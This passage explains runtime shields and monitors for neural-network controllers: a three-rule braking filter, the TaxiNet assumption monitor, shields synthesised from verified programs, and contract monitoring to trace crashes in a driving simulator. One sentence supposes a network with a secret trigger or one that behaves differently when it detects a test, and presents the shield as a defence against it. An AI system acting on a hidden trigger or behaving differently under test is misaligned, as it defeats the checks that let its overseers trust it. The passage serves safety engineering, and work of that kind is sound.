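1. If the current estimate is 29 m or less, or an earlier one was and the car has not stopped since, send full braking.
2. Otherwise, send the network's command if it arrived on time and lies between 0 and 1.
3. If it did not arrive on time or lies outside that range, send full braking.

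The network and the filter together meet the controller's contract, whatever the network outputs. From the first estimate of 29 m or less until the car stops, the first rule sends full braking, as the contract requires. Before that, the contract permits any command from 0 to 1, and the other two rules always send a command in that range. The brakes also receive a valid command at every step, as their own contract assumes.

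The earlier proof that the car stops in time used only the controller's contract, so it now holds for any network. The team can retrain the network without repeating any part of the safety proof. The car will still brake even if the network has a secret trigger or behaves differently when it detects a test. The engineers have to verify the filter, which has three rules and one bit of memory, but not the network. They also have to make sure the filter keeps running if the network crashes or takes up all the computing time.

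This filter is stricter than necessary at low speed. A car approaching at 5 m/s has to brake at 29 m and stops about 25 m short of the obstacle. If the car doesn't speed up when nobody brakes, a less intrusive filter could use the looser, speed-dependent limit described earlier and wait until

e ≤ v²/16 + v/10 + 2,

where e is the estimate and v the speed. The limit is still 29 m at 20 m/s, but only about 4 m at 5 m/s. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) calls a shield minimally intervening if every intervention is necessary, meaning that without it a disturbance could take the system out of the states where the shield can guarantee safety.

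### What the filter depends on

The filter needs correct inputs. Suppose a faulty distance sensor reports 10 m too much at every step. The estimates still change by plausible amounts, so the assumption monitor raises no alarm. The filter starts braking when the obstacle is only 17 to 19 m away, and a car travelling at 20 m/s hits it at 10 to 11 m/s. Improving the filter would not reveal the fault, but adding a second, independent sensor could.

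The shield also needs a safe fallback in every state where it might intervene. A car approaching a stationary obstacle can brake, but an aircraft in flight cannot stop. Even for the car, full braking is a fallback only while there is enough distance to stop, so the shield must act before that distance runs out. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* gives the lack of an obvious fallback as a reason to verify the network beforehand instead.

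The shield can enforce only guarantees that it can check from present and past signals. This excludes liveness properties and success rates, such as succeeding in 99% of runs. A monitor can detect a collision only after it has happened, so the engineers have to find a condition, such as the 29 m threshold, that fails while there is still time to act.

The shield ensures safety but not good performance. The filter allows a network to brake fully at every step, and if the network never brakes, every approach to an obstacle ends in an emergency stop. Tests are still needed to check whether the network drives well, but a fault they miss no longer leads to a crash.

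### The TaxiNet assumption as a monitor

Păsăreanu and colleagues tested an assumption monitor on TaxiNet, the taxiing system whose neural network estimates the plane's position and heading from camera images. They used the version of the derived assumption stated only in terms of the estimates, because the plane cannot observe its true position. The monitor checks each estimate before the controller acts on it, and goes to an abort state if the estimate violates the assumption. A shield would act one stage later, on the controller's steering commands.

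The experiment was a calculation on a model in which the error rates described earlier replaced the camera and network. Using the probabilistic model checker PRISM, the researchers confirmed that the monitored system never violates either safety property. They then calculated the probability that a more accurate and a less accurate network would each violate the assumption within a given number of steps. This probability approached 1 for both as the number of steps grew, but much more slowly for the more accurate network.

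Based on the error rates listed in the paper, the monitor on the coarsest grid aborts within 10 estimates in about 49% of runs, within 20 in about 75% and within 50 in about 97%. The main cause is that the network misclassifies a straight heading as a left one about 30% of the time. The controller then turns right, and the plane ends up right of centre and heading right, where the network violates its local specification about a quarter of the time.

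*Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, a set of slides by Păsăreanu, describes the monitor as safe but says it prevents the system from operating. A more lenient monitor would not help, because the assumption is already the weakest one, and in this model each abort comes just before the plane would otherwise break a safety limit. The system needs a better network or a way to continue after an abort.

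The guarantee is also weaker than it looks because it relies on a model with no disturbances. In that model, the monitor could replace every forbidden estimate with a permitted one, and the plane could taxi without a camera. This would be reckless on a real taxiway, where wind and wheel slip move the plane. The model also ends at the abort, but a real plane still has to stop before it leaves the taxiway.

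The slides describe a second monitor, which checks the network's internal activations for patterns associated with wrong estimates. It requires white-box access to the network, unlike the monitor on the estimates. Of the 11,108 images used to measure the error rates, 9,125 (82.1%) passed the check. After a set number of failed checks, the system aborts, for example by handing control to the pilot.

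Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) demonstrates a milder response than an abort. The company's engineers deliberately used a poorly trained taxiing network, in one case trained only on morning images and then run at 4 p.m. The monitor commanded the aircraft to slow down or halt, depending on the aircraft's predicted distance from the centre line.

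### Making a shield from the controller's own behaviour

The braking filter was easy to write because braking is an obvious fallback. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2019) generates a fallback from the network for systems that don't have an obvious one. It queries the network as a black box but requires equations for the plant.

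First, a search program looks for a simple formula that imitates the network's commands. For a pendulum that has to stay upright, with angle η and angular velocity ω, it found

command = −12.05η − 5.87ω.

The search rewards formulas that behave like the network in simulated runs and heavily penalises those that reach unsafe states. A solver then looks for a polynomial E that is positive in every unsafe state, at most zero in every starting state and never increases from one step to the next under the formula. If it finds one, the states with E ≤ 0 form an invariant, which proves the formula safe. If it finds none, the method tries a smaller set of starting states, and eventually combines several formulas to cover the whole set.

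The shield uses the plant's equations to predict the state that the network's command would produce. If that state lies inside the invariant, the shield passes the command to the plant. Otherwise, it sends the formula's command, which keeps the system inside the invariant.

Zhu and colleagues tested 15 simulated systems, each in 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps. The table shows five of them. The last two columns give the average number of steps before the system settled.

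| System | Failures without shield | Interventions in 5 million steps | Extra computing time | Steps to settle, shielded network | Steps to settle, program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC motor | 0 | 0 | 2.0% | 11.9 | 12.2 |
| Pendulum | 60 | 65 | 9.7% | 44.2 | 58.6 |
| Self-driving car | 61 | 236 | 4.7% | 145.9 | 513.6 |
| Eight-car platoon | 40 | 1,080 | 6.1% | 38.5 | 55.4 |
| Oscillator with filter | 371 | 93,703 | 21.3% | 693.5 | 1,135.3 |

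The shield prevented every failure, and in seven of the 15 systems it never intervened. It intervened most in the oscillator, where it still replaced fewer than 2% of commands, though about a quarter of these interventions were unnecessary. In the platoon, the network often output another unsafe command right after a correction, so one dangerous situation could need many interventions. The verified program could have controlled each system alone, but all 15 took longer to settle under it, which is the reason to keep the network.

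A shield can also adapt an old network to a new task. When the researchers added an obstacle to the self-driving task, a larger network failed 203 times in 1,000 runs. Generating a new shield took 392 seconds, while training a network of this size took at least 1,500. The shield prevented the collisions but intervened about 108 times per run.

These results are good evidence that a shield need not interfere much with a well-trained network. They are weaker evidence of safety on real machines, because the simulator used the same equations as the shield. If the equations are wrong, a command that the shield predicts to be safe may take the system outside the invariant.

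*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) addresses this dependence on a fixed model. It proves safety offline for a model with unknown parameters, then estimates those parameters from measurements during operation. Because the estimates can be wrong, the method uses a fixed safety budget, set at 10⁻³ in total in some experiments and 10⁻⁷ per episode in others. Shielding increased computing time during training by at most 15%. The form of the model still has to be right, because measurements cannot correct for effects that the equations leave out.

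Other recent methods change when the checking happens. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) verifies a neural-network safety certificate while the system runs. It needs no access to the controller, and in a satellite rendezvous task it detected violations with little extra computation. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) does the checking before operation. It overrides the original controller in a finite set of regions, so the machine needs no safety calculations or backup controller during operation.

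*Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) compares shielding with repairing a certificate once for each new obstacle, using 200 runs of each method per setting. Repair succeeded in every run, while shielding succeeded in 97% and 99% of runs in two of the settings. The shield intervened between 241 and 1,354 times per setting. In the 97% setting, shielding took 573 seconds in total and repair took 96. If success means staying safe, the 97% score implies that the shield's model was incorrect or its fallback did not work. Repair may not be perfectly reliable either, since 200 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 2.3% at 99% confidence.

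### Tracing failures to components

Monitors can also help explain a failure afterwards. If engineers have proved that the component contracts together imply the system property, checking each contract against the recorded run shows which component, or which assumption about the outside world, failed. *Formal Methods for Test and Evaluation* (Graebener, 2024) uses the contract program Pacti to trace a system guarantee back to its possible causes, which leaves fewer statements to check.

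*Leveraging Contracts for Failure Monitoring and Identification in Automated Driving Systems* (Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta, 2024) applied this idea to InterFuser, a learned driving agent, in the CARLA simulator. The agent drove on a three-lane highway with two other cars. Its contract required it to brake whenever the gap to the car ahead was at most its stopping distance plus 1 m. The perception contract limited the error in the other cars' positions to 2 m and required their lanes to be correct. The control contract required braking whenever the estimated positions showed danger. A model checker proved in a few seconds that these contracts and those of the environment together rule out crashes into a car ahead.

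The researchers ran each of 144 scenarios in two kinds of weather, which gave 288 traces and 62 crashes. Perception violated its contract in 169 traces and control violated its own in 127, which means that many violations did not lead to a crash. To find what caused each crash, the researchers looked only at the unbroken period of danger just before it.

In 57 crashes, the agent violated its braking contract during this period. Perception and control both failed in 51 of these, perception alone in five and control alone in one. The monitors therefore rarely traced a crash to a single component. Splitting control into a planner and a braking decision helped only slightly, because both parts failed in 41 of the 52 crashes where control had failed.

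In two other crashes, perception failed but the agent still met its braking contract. The last three crashes happened without any of the agent's contracts failing, which the proof had ruled out. The cause was a mistake in the definition of a crash. Another car had hit the agent's car from behind while changing lanes and dragged it forward, and the simulator counted this as a frontal collision.

An agent that breaks its contract before a crash might have crashed even if it had kept the contract. In 61 of the 62 cases, the gap never exceeded the car's stopping distance during the period of danger. Other cars often cut in too closely, which the environment's contracts forbid. Braking might still have prevented some of those crashes, because the stopping distance is calculated for a stationary obstacle and the car ahead was usually moving. Finding out would mean rerunning each scenario with an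 agent that brakes as required.

The method also needs more information than a car has on the road, because the perception monitor compared the agent's estimates with the true positions from the simulator. The monitors could separate perception failures from control failures only because InterFuser outputs its estimates of the other cars. With a network that turns images directly into steering and braking, the same monitors could show that the agent failed to brake, but not whether it had failed to detect the car ahead.
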